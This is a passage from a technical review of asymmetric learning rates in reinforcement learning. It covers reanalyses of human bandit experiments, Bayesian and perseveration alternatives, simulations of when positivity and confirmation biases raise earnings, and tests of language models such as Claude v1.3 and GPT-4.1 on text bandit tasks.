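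Averaging over many people doesn't remove the error either, because a tendency to repeat choices creates a large false bias, while a tendency to alternate creates only a small one in the other direction. In a simulated group whose members alternated on average, with a mean φ of −1, the combined model still produced a false bias of +0.04.

### What survives in the ten experiments

For the final test, Vidal-Perez and colleagues fitted everything without priors. They measured the bias as the difference, α+ − α−, and as the relative difference, (α+ − α−)/(α+ + α−). The table shows which experiments had a larger bias than the simulated repeaters.

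| Experiment | People | Trials each | Outcomes shown | Plain difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre and colleagues, 1 | 50 | 96 | Chosen | Yes | Yes |
| Lefebvre and colleagues, 2 | 35 | 96 | Chosen | Yes | No |
| Palminteri and colleagues, 1 | 20 | 192 | Chosen | No | No |
| Palminteri and colleagues, 2 | 20 | 192 | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Chambon and colleagues, 1 | 24 | 720 | Chosen | No | Yes |
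| Chambon and colleagues, 2 | 24 | 640 | Both | Yes | No |
| Chambon and colleagues, 3 | 30 | 360 | Chosen | No | No |
| Chambon and colleagues, 4 | 20 | 600 | Chosen | Yes | Yes |
| Sugawara and Katahira, 1 | 143 | 192 | Chosen | No | No |
| Sugawara and Katahira, 2 | 143 | 192 | Both | No | No |

Five experiments pass the stricter test on the plain difference, four pass on the relative difference, and only three pass on both. The older method, which fitted the combined model with priors, gave six for the plain difference and eight for the relative one, so the stricter test matters much more for the relative difference. The correction can also make a nonsignificant result significant. In Lefebvre's second experiment, the plain difference was not significantly above zero in an ordinary test, but it was significantly above what the simulated repeaters produced.

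In the meta-analysis, the bias exceeded the simulated bias on both measures (p < 0.001). Vidal-Perez and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on simulated equal learners, and it correctly found no bias in any experiment or in the pooled data. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, also hold that both unequal updating and gradual perseveration are detectable in people.

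The online study weakens this result. It had by far the largest sample, 143 people, and found no bias beyond habit in either version. The meta-analysis averages over experiments, so it appears to give those 143 people no more weight than a group of 20. The time limit may explain why the online participants differed, but showing this would require repeating the online experiment without the limit.

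### A task that needs no fitted learning rates

Researchers have also looked for patterns of choice that would reveal unequal learning without a fitted model. Two such patterns appeared in the original experiments. People settled on a favourite among equally good options, and they were slow to leave an option after the payoffs reversed. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found both patterns in simulated learners that learned equally from wins and losses but had a habit of repeating their choices.

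A third pattern is, in principle, more useful for telling a bias from a habit. When a risky option and a safe one have the same average payoff, a strong positivity bias makes learners prefer the risky one, while a habit makes them prefer the safe one. But in the simulations, learners preferred the risky option only when their bias was larger than people usually show. With a smaller bias, they still preferred the safe option, as can happen when a few early losses put them off the risky one before they have tried it enough. A habit could also hide a real bias by pushing choices back toward the safe option.

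A fourth test uses cases where people have just chosen the same option twice and measures how the two outcomes combine to affect the next choice. If people learn more from wins, a recent win should reduce the influence of the outcome before it. Sugawara and Katahira ran this test on their online data and found no sign of unequal learning. Finding that pattern would not have been enough to establish unequal learning, because Vidal-Perez and colleagues showed that in an ordinary bandit task a habit, or even a tendency to alternate, produces the same pattern as a positivity bias.

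They propose a new task with four options. Two have an average payoff of 2 and two have an average of 1. Within each pair, one option's payoffs vary more (a standard deviation of 1) than the other's (0.5). In the first phase, people choose between a high-average option and a low-average one and see both outcomes, with 50 trials for each of two pairings. In the second phase, they choose between options with the same average and get no feedback.

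A learner with confirmation bias might learn at a rate of 0.3 from outcomes that favour its choice and 0.1 from those that don't. If it always picks the high option in the first phase, then by the same reasoning as for wins and misses, its estimates of the high options settle at about 2.4 for the variable one and 2.2 for the steadier one. Its estimates of the low options, which it always rejects, settle at about 0.6 for the variable one and 0.8 for the steadier one. In the second phase it will therefore prefer the more variable of the two high options and the steadier of the two low ones.

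An equal learner with a habit should have no preference, because it has chosen the two high options about equally often and rejected the two low options about equally often. Someone who simply likes risk would prefer the more variable option in both pairs. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated the biased learner and the equal learner with a habit, and both behaved as predicted. The next step is to run the task with people.

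### A Bayesian learner that looks biased

The simulation test compares real people with equal learners who have a choice trace. Other kinds of equal learner might also repeat their choices often enough to look biased. Vidal-Perez and colleagues mention several, including people who come to like an option more because they chose it, people with random errors in their estimates, and people whose learning rates fall over time.

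Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, worked out the case of falling learning rates. He considered a learner that uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, and starts by treating every possible win rate as equally likely. After w wins in n outcomes, its estimate for an option is

Q = (w + 1) / (n + 2)

One more win changes the estimate to (w + 2) / (n + 3), and one more miss changes it to (w + 1) / (n + 3). In both cases the estimate moves by 1 / (n + 3) of the prediction error, so the learning rate is the same for wins and misses. The rate falls with experience, from 1/3 for the first outcome to 1/27 for the twenty-fifth.

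When Godara fitted the usual model with constant learning rates to this Bayesian learner's choices, he found both positivity bias and confirmation bias. He attributes this to the learner switching between options less often than a constant, equal learning rate would predict. Suppose both options pay half the time and the learner sees both outcomes on every trial. With a constant rate of 0.2, the typical gap between the two estimates is about 0.24, and a single outcome can move an estimate by 0.1, so the option with the higher estimate changes often. For the Bayesian learner, the typical gap is about 0.25 after two trials and still 0.13 after 24. By then a single outcome moves an estimate by only about 0.02, so the learner tends to stay with whichever option has the higher estimate. A model with constant rates can reproduce this only by making the rates unequal, which keeps the estimates apart.

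Godara also compared models on the Palminteri data in which people saw both outcomes. By BIC, where lower is better, the Bayesian model scored 22.1, the confirmation model 23.3 and the model with one constant learning rate 24.6. These gaps are small and depend on the penalty for extra parameters, since the Bayesian model has one and the confirmation model has three. The size of the penalty implies that each fit used only 24 choices. Without the penalty, the confirmation model fits better than the Bayesian one. None of the models included a habit, and Godara does not conclude that people are Bayesian. He suggests that a model with both a bias and falling learning rates may describe them best, and expects it to show a smaller bias than a model with constant rates.

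The two accounts differ in what people come to expect. If an option pays half the time, a Bayesian learner's estimate approaches 50%, while a biased learner's estimate stays higher if that option is its favourite. Godara proposes teaching people about a new option at the end of the task and then offering it against an old one. If the old option pays 50% of the time and the new one 60%, a Bayesian learner should usually choose the new one, while a biased learner who expects the old one to pay 75% of the time should usually choose the old one.

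If people learned about the new option by choosing it freely during training, a biased learner would overrate that one too. Forced trials would reduce this problem, since Chambon and colleagues found no bias on them. People might also stay with the old option out of habit, so the experiment would have to measure habit separately.

### Learning rates that follow the size of the surprise

*Learning From Success or Failure?* let the learning rates vary in a different way. In this study, 113 students each drew 100 cards from four decks in the Iowa Gambling Task. Two decks pay large amounts but lose money overall because of occasional big losses. The other two pay less but come out ahead. (The 224 degrees of freedom in the study's statistical tests come from treating each student's two learning rates as if they belonged to two different people.)

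As described earlier, a positivity bias appeared when the model's learning rates were constant and disappeared when they could vary (p = 0.94). Both models included a repetition term. In the varying-rate model, each rate moved towards the size of the latest surprise, so a large win or loss made the student learn faster for a while. This model did not describe the students any better, as the comparison favoured constant rates for 55 students and varying rates for 54. These data therefore leave open whether the bias is real.

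The decks make the question hard to answer because gains and losses come in different sizes. A better test would use good and bad surprises of the same size, equally often and at the same stage of the task. People should then respond equally to both kinds if their learning rate depends only on the size of recent surprises, but more to the good ones if they have a true bias.

### Losing interest in the option left behind

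People may also stay with a favourite because their opinion of the alternative gets worse while they aren't choosing it. In *Devaluation of Unchosen Options*, Zhou, Guo and Yu explain persistent choices with a Bayesian model in which the learner assumes that payoffs can change at any time. Old information about an unchosen option becomes less relevant, so the learner's estimate of its payoff drifts back towards that of a typical option. For example, if the learner expects a typical option to pay 30% of the time and thinks there is a 20% chance of a change on each trial, an estimate of 50% falls to about 37% after five trials without choosing that option. They found that their model described people's choices better than unequal learning rates did.

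In the Bayesian model, the favourite looks good because the alternative has lost value, whereas unequal learning makes people overrate the favourite itself. Researchers could distinguish the two by offering people a choice between the favourite and a lottery with stated odds. Someone who picks a favourite that pays 50% of the time over a stated 60% chance of the same prize is probably overrating it, unless they chose it out of habit.

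Another test is to show people both outcomes on every trial. Their information about the rejected and chosen options is then equally recent, so under the model the rejected option should not lose more value. The model therefore cannot easily explain the bias in Palminteri's experiment that showed both outcomes.

### Starting from zero

In *Why do valence asymmetries emerge in value learning?*, Hao, Cabrera-Haro and colleagues (2022) studied a different sign of unequal learning. In some pairs of images in their task, one image leads to a win 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. In other pairs, the images lead to losses with the same probabilities. Although the two kinds of pair mirror each other, people find the better image more reliably in the winning pairs.

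A model with a single learning rate reproduces this result if every estimate starts at zero. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the true values are 0.8 and 0.2 in a winning pair and −0.2 and −0.8 in a losing pair. A learner may know the better image's value but have tried the worse image so rarely that its estimate of that image's value is only halfway from zero to the truth. Its estimates are then 0.8 and 0.1 in the winning pair, a gap of 0.7, and −0.2 and −0.4 in the losing pair, a gap of 0.2. At β = 5, the learner picks the better image 97% of the time in the winning pair and 73% of the time in the losing pair.

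Hao and colleagues simulated 191 people who had done the task and found a similar difference between winning and losing pairs. The difference shrank but remained when they gave the model the learning rate and β that earn the most. A memory test supports the idea that people start with estimates near zero. After the task, people were very good at identifying the image that won 80% of the time but poor at identifying the one that won 20% of the time. The model showed the same pattern because its estimate for the second image had stayed near zero.

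This result is about how often people choose correctly, so it doesn't directly explain why fitted values of α+ exceed α−. But as described earlier, Ni and colleagues showed that wrong assumptions about people's starting expectations can also distort the fitted rates. Researchers could reduce the effect of these expectations by having people sample every option equally often before they choose freely. If the difference between winning and losing pairs came from starting expectations, it should then shrink, while a true bias should still affect how people learn once the free choices begin.

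### How much of the human finding stands

Nobody disputes that people keep choosing the options they favour, but the reanalyses change the estimate of how much unequal learning contributes to this. Vidal-Perez and colleagues pool the ten experiments and estimate that α+ exceeds α− by about 0.1, which still includes the small false bias. For Palminteri's experiment with both outcomes shown, a model that leaves out habit gives average learning rates of 0.52 and 0.15, a difference of 0.37.

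The smaller figure implies much less overrating. A learner with rates of 0.52 and 0.15 would eventually expect an option that wins 50% of the time to win 78% of the time. With rates of 0.45 and 0.35, it would expect 56%.

Claims about differences between individuals are weaker than the claim about the average, because the size of the false bias depends on how strong a person's habit is and how random their choices are. For example, if people with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeat choices more, the combined model could make them appear to learn less from bad outcomes even if their learning is normal. The same problem affects the earlier finding that people with unequal learning rates had stronger brain responses to prediction errors, since some of them may have had stronger habits rather than unequal learning rates.

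The pooled result makes it unlikely that a gradual habit explains the whole bias. It is much weaker evidence on whether falling learning rates explain it, because the simulated equal learners all had constant rates. The best evidence against falling rates is Chambon and colleagues' finding that the bias disappears when a computer makes the choice, since a learning rate that falls with experience should fall on those trials too. But fitting the constant-rate model might still produce a false bias on free trials only, and testing this would require a simulation like Vidal-Perez and colleagues'. On the present data, people most likely have a small average bias in how they learn from their own choices, and habit accounts for much of the repetition that the early studies attributed to that bias.

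## Theory and simulations of when unequal learning pays

A learner with a positivity bias overrates the options it chooses, but it can still collect more reward than an accurate learner. Its total reward depends only on which options it picks, and wrong estimates can improve those picks by making the better option stand out. Whether they do depends on how often the options give rewards, which outcomes the learner sees, how noisy its choices are and how quickly the rewards change.

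### Scarce and plentiful rewards

*Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes* (Cazé and van der Meer, 2010) compared three simulated learners. One learned more from good surprises than from bad ones, one did the opposite, and one learned equally from both. The learner that favoured good surprises did best when the two options gave a reward 10% and 20% of the time, and the learner that favoured bad surprises did best when the rates were 80% and 90%. This was a conference abstract, and the full paper followed in 2013.

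The formula for the settled estimate explains both results. Suppose the learner sees only the outcomes of its own choices, and its learning rates are 0.3 after good surprises and 0.1 after bad ones. Options that give a reward 10% and 40% of the time end up with estimates of 0.25 and 0.67, so a true gap of 0.30 becomes 0.42. Options that give a reward 60% and 90% of the time end up at 0.82 and 0.96. The same true gap shrinks to 0.15 because both estimates are close to 1, the highest possible value. Swapping the two rates reverses the effect, and the 60% and 90% options end up at 0.33 and 0.75, a gap of 0.42.

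A wider gap helps because choices are noisy. Under the softmax rule with β = 5, a learner with accurate estimates picks the better option 82% of the time in both settings. The learner with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 picks it 89% of the time when rewards are scarce and 67% of the time when they are plentiful. Over 100 choices, the bias adds about two wins in the scarce setting and results in about four fewer in the plentiful one.

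Cazé and van der Meer found the same pattern with an epsilon-greedy learner, which picks the option with the higher estimate except on a fixed share of trials, when it picks at random. The size of the gap between the estimates affects this learner's choices only indirectly, by changing how easily their order can flip. Accurate estimates of two similar options are close together, so a short run of luck can put the worse one ahead, and a wider gap makes this less likely.

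The formula also shows where the effect changes direction. If b is the ratio α+/α−, and the options pay with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

settled gap = true gap × b / [(1 + (b − 1)p₁) × (1 + (b − 1)p₂)]

When two options have nearly equal chances of winning, learning three times as fast from wins as from losses widens the gap between their estimated values only if both win less than about 37% of the time. If the two chances add up to one, as with the 25% and 75% symbols in the human experiments, any difference between the two learning rates narrows the gap once both estimates have settled.

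### Whether people adjust their rates

If people tuned their learning rates to their surroundings, α+ should be higher where rewards are scarce and α− higher where they are plentiful. Samuel Gershman tested this in his 2015 paper *Do learning rates adapt to the distribution of rewards?* Lefebvre and colleagues (2022) report that his participants, and later those of Chambon and colleagues, had similar learning rates whether rewards were common or rare. Palminteri and colleagues fitted the rates separately for each type of symbol pair in their 2017 experiments and found that no single type was responsible for the bias.

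People adjust to how quickly payoffs change. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, Pulcu and Browning varied the volatility of good and bad outcomes independently, and participants changed their learning rates in response.

A bias that stays the same whether rewards are plentiful or scarce can't be the best response to both settings, though it could be a compromise across the settings a person meets. Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that people may instead discount bad news only when they are confident they chose well. They also mention a study in which heart surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but showed no such preference for their colleagues' successes. That would fit a bias tied to one's own choices better than a rule for handling scarce rewards.

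### Gambles and sure payoffs

Unequal learning rates also change how a learner treats risk. Suppose one option pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always pays 0.5. As with the point machines described earlier, unequal rates distort only the gamble's estimate. With a rate of 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses, that estimate settles at 0.75, and at β = 5 the learner takes the gamble 78% of the time. With the rates swapped, the estimate settles at 0.25 and the learner takes the gamble 22% of the time.

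When the two options have the same average reward, neither preference lowers the average score. If the sure option gives 0.7 points instead, an equal learner still takes the gamble on 27% of trials because of noise, but the learner with a positivity bias takes it on 56%. Over 100 choices, the biased learner scores about 6 points less than the equal learner because it gambles more.

Designers of learning programs can use this effect on purpose. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) transformed the prediction errors a program learns from, and showed that the resulting algorithms converge under the usual conditions. The program avoids risk if it gives more weight to bad surprises and seeks risk if it gives more weight to good ones. Another way to make a program cautious is to change how it values its total reward.

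People vary in the same way. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, Niv and colleagues found in 2012 that people with a higher α− learned to avoid risky options, while those with a higher α+ learned to seek them. Part of this correlation comes from how the rates are estimated. Researchers fit a model to people's choices, so a person who avoids a gamble after losing will get a high α−.

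### Seeing what the rejected option would have paid

When the learner sees both options' outcomes, confirmation bias lowers the rejected option's estimate as well as raising the chosen one's, so the upper limit of 1 on estimates matters much less. For example, a learner might have a learning rate of 0.3 for outcomes that favour its choice and 0.1 for outcomes that don't. If it nearly always picks the better option, its estimates for the options that pay 60% and 90% of the time settle at 0.33 and 0.96. The gap of 0.63 is more than twice the true gap. For the options that pay 10% and 40% of the time, the estimates settle at 0.04 and 0.67, which gives the same gap.

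Lefebvre and colleagues simulated learners to test how much this helps. The tasks ran for 4 to 1,024 trials, and the simulations covered 45 pairs of payoff probabilities and every combination of 19 values for each learning rate. The team compared these learners with one that keeps a plain average of all the outcomes it has seen, which is the best method when payoffs never change and the learner always picks the higher estimate.

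Without noise, the plain average earned about 0.2% more than the best biased learner. With noise, the biased learner earned more:

| β | Best ratio of the two learning rates | Extra earnings from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 6 | 4.6% |
| 3.3 | 7 | 5.5% |

The table uses the best learning rates for each level of noise, so a learner that had to guess them would gain less. The advantage grew with task length and was absent only in the shortest tasks. It also appeared with more than two options. It vanished under extreme noise, because every learner then chose almost at random.

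Lefebvre and colleagues also simulated an agent that learns more from good surprises than bad ones, about both the chosen and the rejected option. This bias helped when both options gave rewards less than half the time and hurt when both gave rewards more than half the time. Of the rules they tried, only confirmation bias worked well in both cases with similar learning rates. That is useful to an agent that doesn't know in advance how often its options will give rewards.

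The bias can also save time. In a drift-diffusion model, a learner gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option, and it gathers evidence faster when its estimates of the options' values are further apart. In Lefebvre and colleagues' simulations, biased learners made both right and wrong choices faster, so even a bias strong enough to reduce accuracy could raise earnings per minute. The researchers caution that this may hold only where rewards outweigh penalties, as in the simulated task.

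All these benefits depend on noise that the learner can't reduce. Under the softmax rule, multiplying the gap by some number has the same effect as multiplying β by that number. In the earlier example with options that pay 10% and 40% of the time, an accurate learner with β raised from 5 to about 7 would choose as well as the biased one. Lefebvre and colleagues accept that an unbiased learner with less noise could match a biased learner with more. They suggest that evolution may have favoured a strong bias because our ancestors often had to decide quickly, and so noisily, whereas people today can often take their time.

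The comparison between people and the simulations used the 2017 experiment in which Palminteri and colleagues showed participants the outcomes of both options. Most people's fitted learning rates were close to the ones that would have earned the most, given each person's estimated noise. However, those rates came from a model without a habit term, and the reanalyses found that leaving this term out exaggerates the bias, so the match may partly reflect people's habits.

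### Getting stuck on the worse option

Confirmation bias can also preserve a mistake. Suppose a learner sees the outcomes of two options, one that pays 25% of the time and one that pays 75% of the time, but has come to prefer the worse one and always picks it. If it learns three times as fast from outcomes that confirm its choice as from those that contradict it, its estimates for both options settle at 0.5. With any higher ratio, the worse option's estimate stays higher on average, so the learner keeps choosing it and the bias keeps favouring it.

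Lefebvre and colleagues derived the ratio at which this trap appears. For a learner that always picks the higher estimate, it is

critical ratio = √(odds that the better option pays / odds that the worse option pays)

The critical ratio is about 1.9 for options that give a reward 65% and 35% of the time, and about 1.2 for options that do so 55% and 45% of the time. A learner therefore gets stuck on the worse option more easily when the options are similar, although it then loses less reward.

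Noise weakens the trap, because a learner that sometimes picks the better option by accident will update in that option's favour on those trials. If the learner picks the option with the lower estimate 20% of the time, the critical ratio for the 65% and 35% options rises to 3.

The simulations with these two options show both effects. A learner with rates of 0.35 and 0.15 chose the better option more often than one with equal rates of 0.25. With rates of 0.45 and 0.05, some learners settled on the better option and others on the worse one. A learner stuck on the worse option can still escape by luck, which took about 500 trials in one run that Lefebvre and colleagues plotted.

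### Payoffs that change

In the earlier example of a symbol whose payoff rate fell from 83% to 17%, a positivity bias doubled the number of misses the learner needed before its estimate fell below one half. With learning rates of 0.1 after good surprises and 0.3 after bad ones, a single miss is enough. But the symbol misses 17% of the time even before the reversal, so this learner's estimate will sometimes fall below one half when nothing has changed.

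The best balance between the learning rates for wins (α+) and losses (α−) depends on how often payoffs reverse. In the simulations in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, a low α− tended to bring more reward when payoffs were stable. When payoffs changed, higher values of both rates helped, and α− mattered more than α+.

Learners that see the outcomes of both options have an easier task, because they can also see when the option they didn't choose starts to win. Lefebvre and colleagues tested such learners with one reversal, three reversals or payoffs that drifted gradually. When choices were noisy, some degree of confirmation bias earned more than the best single learning rate in every case. When choices had no noise, none of the biases did significantly better than equal learning, and a learning-rate ratio of about three, which another study had estimated for people, would reduce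 earnings in changing conditions.

### Learners that watch each other

A learner that can't see what its rejected option would have yielded may see the result when someone else chooses it. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024), in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, simulated groups in which every member sees all the others' choices and outcomes. If one member picks A and another picks B and loses, the first treats that loss as support for its own choice and learns from it at the higher rate.

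The simulations used groups of 1 to 20 learners with β = 4 in three settings: poor (the options paid 30% and 10% of the time), mixed (60% and 40%), and rich (90% and 70%). Members with learning rates of 0.15 and 0.05 earned more than members with equal rates of 0.1, except when learning alone in the mixed setting or in groups of fewer than four in the rich one. Larger groups benefited more from the bias, while group size made little difference to unbiased learners.

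The settled estimates again suggest why. In the rich setting, a lone learner with a ratio of three ends up with estimates of 0.96 and 0.88 for the two options, which are hard to tell apart. If it always picks the better option but can watch others try the worse one, its estimate of the worse option falls to about 0.44.

Stronger biases needed larger groups. In the rich setting, the group size at which biased learners caught up with unbiased ones was two for a ratio of 3, three for a ratio of about 5.7, and between four and six for a ratio of 9. Bergerot and colleagues also measured how likely a member was to choose the better option after 1,000 trials in the rich setting:

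| Group size | Equal rates | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | – | 69% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | 87% |

The best ratio for both group sizes was between 2 and 3. In the poor setting, performance rose as the bias got stronger, then levelled off.

In the mixed and rich settings, a strong bias also divided pairs of learners. One learned to favour the better option, while the other chose almost at random in the rich setting or favoured the worse option in the mixed one. Both learners saw the same outcomes but weighted them differently, because each outcome supported one learner's choice and counted against the other's. In groups of five, most runs ended in agreement. Making all the learners explore more also removed the division, although small biased groups still earned less than unbiased ones in the rich setting.

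### Evolving a bias and a habit

Perseveration also makes a learner stick with its choices, so it might bring the same benefits without distorting any estimates. Hoxha and colleagues compared perseveration with unequal learning by letting simulated learners evolve. Each learner had its own values of α+, α−, β, τ and φ, where τ and φ set the speed and strength of the choice trace described earlier. In each generation, 1,000 learners made 160 choices each and saw only the outcomes of the options they chose. The 5% that chose the better option least often had no descendants, the 5% that chose it most often had two each, and the rest had one. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 200 generations for each setting.

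The first simulations used options that paid 25% and 75% of the time, with a new pair of options after every 20 trials. A positivity bias evolved in every run, whatever values the population started with. Perseveration evolved much less consistently. It appeared in every run when the population started with a strong habit or with all values at zero, and in 64% of runs when the population started with equal learning rates and no habit. When the population started with a positivity bias and no habit, a slight tendency to alternate evolved in every run.

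The researchers then varied the setting, starting each population with random values. The table shows the average difference between the evolved learning rates, as well as the share of runs in which perseveration evolved.

| Setting | α+ − α− | Runs with perseveration |
|---|---|---|
| Options pay 5% and 95% | 0.18 | 84% |
| Options pay 25% and 75% | 0.21 | 52% |
| Options pay 45% and 55% | 0.08 | 0% |
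| Options pay 5% and 55% | 0.52 | 52% |
| Options pay 45% and 95% | −0.03 | 80% |
| 25% and 75%, new pair every 80 trials | 0.15 | 100% |
| 25% and 75%, new pair every 5 trials | 0.40 | 36% |

Small differences between rows mean little. A second set of 100 runs with the 25% and 75% options gave a difference of 0.27 instead of 0.21, and perseveration in 36% of runs instead of 52%.

Consistent with Cazé and van der Meer's result, the bias was largest where rewards were scarce and turned slightly negative where they were plentiful. But the values that learners' estimates settle on can't explain why a positivity bias evolved when the options were rewarded 25% and 75% of the time, because the bias narrows the gap between those values. Hoxha and colleagues argue that the bias makes learners overrate the better option and underrate the worse one. However, a learner that sees only the outcomes of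 the options it chooses doesn't end up underrating an option it has tried often.

A more likely explanation is that 20 trials leave little time to try the worse option. Suppose a learner tries the worse option once and loses, then stays with the better option until its estimate of that option settles. If both estimates start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2 for wins and losses alike, the learner ends with estimates of 0.40 for the worse option and 0.75 for the better one, a gap of 0.35. With rates of 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses, the estimates are 0.45 and 0.90, a gap of 0.45. The bias raises the estimate of whichever option the learner tries most, and by then that is usually the better one.

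Hoxha and colleagues also added reversals. With one reversal in 160 trials, a positivity bias evolved in 84% to 100% of runs, depending on how predictable the timing was. With seven reversals, it evolved in 52% to 96%. With 31 reversals, or about one every five trials, a negative bias evolved in every run. A tendency to alternate evolved in all of these settings. This tendency helps a learner anticipate reversals, especially when they come at regular intervals.

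These results answer one objection to the human findings, that natural selection should have removed a bias that distorts learning. They don't show that people have the bias because it helps them. If people learned in whatever way helped them most, they should have at most a weak habit in short tasks and should alternate when payoffs change, yet the reanalyses found strong habits in people who did short tasks that included reversals. Training can also produce the bias, as *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) reports for a language model.

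### When the bias helps and when it harms

The table compares learning with a positivity or confirmation bias to equal learning. The effect is on earnings or on how often the learner picks the better option, except in the row on risk.

| Setting | Outcomes the learner sees | Effect of the bias | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both options rarely pay | Chosen | Helps | Cazé and van der Meer |
| Both options usually pay | Chosen | Harms | Cazé and van der Meer |
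| A gamble and a sure payoff with equal averages | Chosen | Neutral on average, but the learner takes more risk | Settled-estimate formula |
| Noisy choices, stable or changing payoffs | Both | Helps if moderate; a strong bias can lock in a mistake | Lefebvre and colleagues |
| No noise, stable payoffs | Both | Neutral at best | Lefebvre and colleagues |
| No noise, changing payoffs | Both | Neutral if slight; harms at a ratio of about three | Lefebvre and colleagues |
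| One reversal in 160 trials | Chosen | Helps | Hoxha and colleagues |
| A reversal about every five trials | Chosen | Harms | Hoxha and colleagues |
| Group of five, both options usually pay | Own and other members' | Helps most at a ratio of 2 to 3 | Bergerot and colleagues |
| Pair, both options usually pay | Own and partner's | Harms if strong | Bergerot and colleagues |

In all of these simulations, the learner sees the option's actual reward. When expectations also affect how outcomes are perceived, as in Yazdanpanah and colleagues' pain experiments, a confirmation bias can make the error grow over time. A judge that marked half of all failures as successes would make options that succeed 10% and 40% of the time appear to succeed 55% and 70% of the time. At those apparent rates, a positivity bias narrows the gap between the options instead of widening it.

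## Language models tested on the choice tasks used with people

A language model can do a bandit task without any change to its weights. The researcher describes the task in a prompt, lists every past choice and payoff, and asks for the next choice. After each answer, the researcher adds the new outcome to the list and prompts the model again. Researchers call learning from such a list in-context learning. These experiments show how a model responds to wins and misses before a designer adds an update rule like the 8% and 4% steps in Liu's agent.

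### Claude v1.3 at the slot machines

For *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues gave an early Anthropic model, Claude v1.3, a text version of Lefebvre and colleagues' symbol task. The prompt replaced the four pairs of symbols with four casinos, each with two slot machines, and the researchers ran the 96-choice task 50 times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so the runs differed mainly because the payoffs and the letters labeling the machines were random.

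The two-rate model fitted the choices much better than the single-rate model, with average learning rates of 0.87 after good surprises and 0.10 after bad ones. If a learner with these rates starts with an estimate of 0.5, one win raises it to about 0.94. The estimate then drops below 0.5 only after six misses in a row. With the rates of 0.36 and 0.22 that Lefebvre and colleagues found in people, it would drop below 0.5 after two misses.

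In another task, the prompt also gave the payoff of the machine that Claude had rejected. The imbalance reversed for that machine, with Claude learning more from worse-than-expected payoffs than from better-than-expected ones. People show the same confirmation bias. The two-rate version of the learning model again fitted better than the four-rate version.

A third task mixed Claude's own choices with lines such as "someone else played Machine H". The fitted learning rates for Claude's own choices were 0.35 (α+) and 0.08 (α−), while a single rate was enough for the other player's outcomes. In the forced trials in Chambon and colleagues' experiments, people still pressed the key, whereas Claude only read that someone else had played. The change in α+ from 0.87 to 0.35 between tasks suggests that neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

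None of these fits included a repetition term. As in the human data, a habit of repeating choices could look like unequal learning, and it could also explain the difference between the results for Claude's own choices and for someone else's. The gap between Claude's two learning rates, 0.77, is about twice the largest gap reported above for people, but only a refit with a repetition term could show how much of it would remain. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could explain the pattern.

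### Small networks trained to solve the task

The same researchers also trained small neural networks on the three tasks. In each training episode, they gave a network new machines with win rates drawn at random from 0 to 100%, and adjusted its weights to increase its total reward. After 5,000 episodes, they froze the weights and tested the network on the tasks Claude had done. The networks earned more than both Claude and people, and the fits showed the same three patterns. Schubert and colleagues concluded that unequal learning can be a rational response to these tasks.

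The networks may not have learned unequally. Earlier work had found that networks trained this way come close to the best possible Bayesian strategy. Godara analysed a Bayesian learner that starts by assuming all win rates are equally likely, which is true in this training. The usual fit wrongly finds a confirmation bias in that learner's choices. Godara worked this out only for tasks that show both outcomes, so his result applies most directly to the networks' second task.

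The third task gives another reason for doubt. A payoff is equally informative about a machine whether the learner chose the machine or was forced to play it, so a near-optimal learner has no reason to treat the two cases differently. If the networks were near-optimal, the difference between their free and forced choices probably came from the fitting method. The researchers estimated the learning rates only from the free choices, which could have caused such an error. Fitting the same models to a simulated Bayesian learner in that task would show whether the method produces this difference.

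### Early luck that hardens into a fixed choice

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. The prompt cast the model as a space explorer who chooses between Planet X and Planet Y and finds either gold or nothing. The model could answer only with one letter, so it could not reason in words. Each model did 200 runs of 100 trials for every combination of payoffs and sampling settings.

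When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models rarely switched. At temperature zero, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 changed planets after 3% of misses, or about twice in a typical run of about 75 misses, and GPT-4.1 did so after 9%. In at least 90% of runs, each model chose one planet at least 80% of the time. People's choices were far more evenly spread in an earlier study used for comparison.

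This persistence did not reduce the models' rewards, since the planets were equally good. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one on 95% to 98% of trials at temperature zero. At higher temperatures the models switched more often, but Gemini also gave more invalid answers.

The models almost always started with Planet X. Over 200 runs, DeepSeek still chose the two planets about equally often, although most individual runs heavily favored one planet. So it must have left X early in many runs and then settled on Y. A pure tendency to repeat the first choice can't explain those switches. Early outcomes influenced its choices much more than later ones, which had little effect.

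The fitted model does not say why, because it has one learning rate and no repetition term. At least three explanations are possible:

- **Unequal learning.** With the rates fitted to Claude v1.3, the estimate for a planet that pays 25% of the time settles at 0.74. If the other planet still has a starting estimate of 0.5, the learner stays.
- **A habit that builds up.** Early misses can still send the learner elsewhere, but after a run of identical choices the habit outweighs them.
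- **Low starting expectations.** Wang and colleagues start both estimates at zero. Once a planet has paid, later misses shrink its estimate but never bring it back to zero. A learner that strictly follows its estimates will therefore stay with the first planet that pays, even if it has a single learning rate and no habit.

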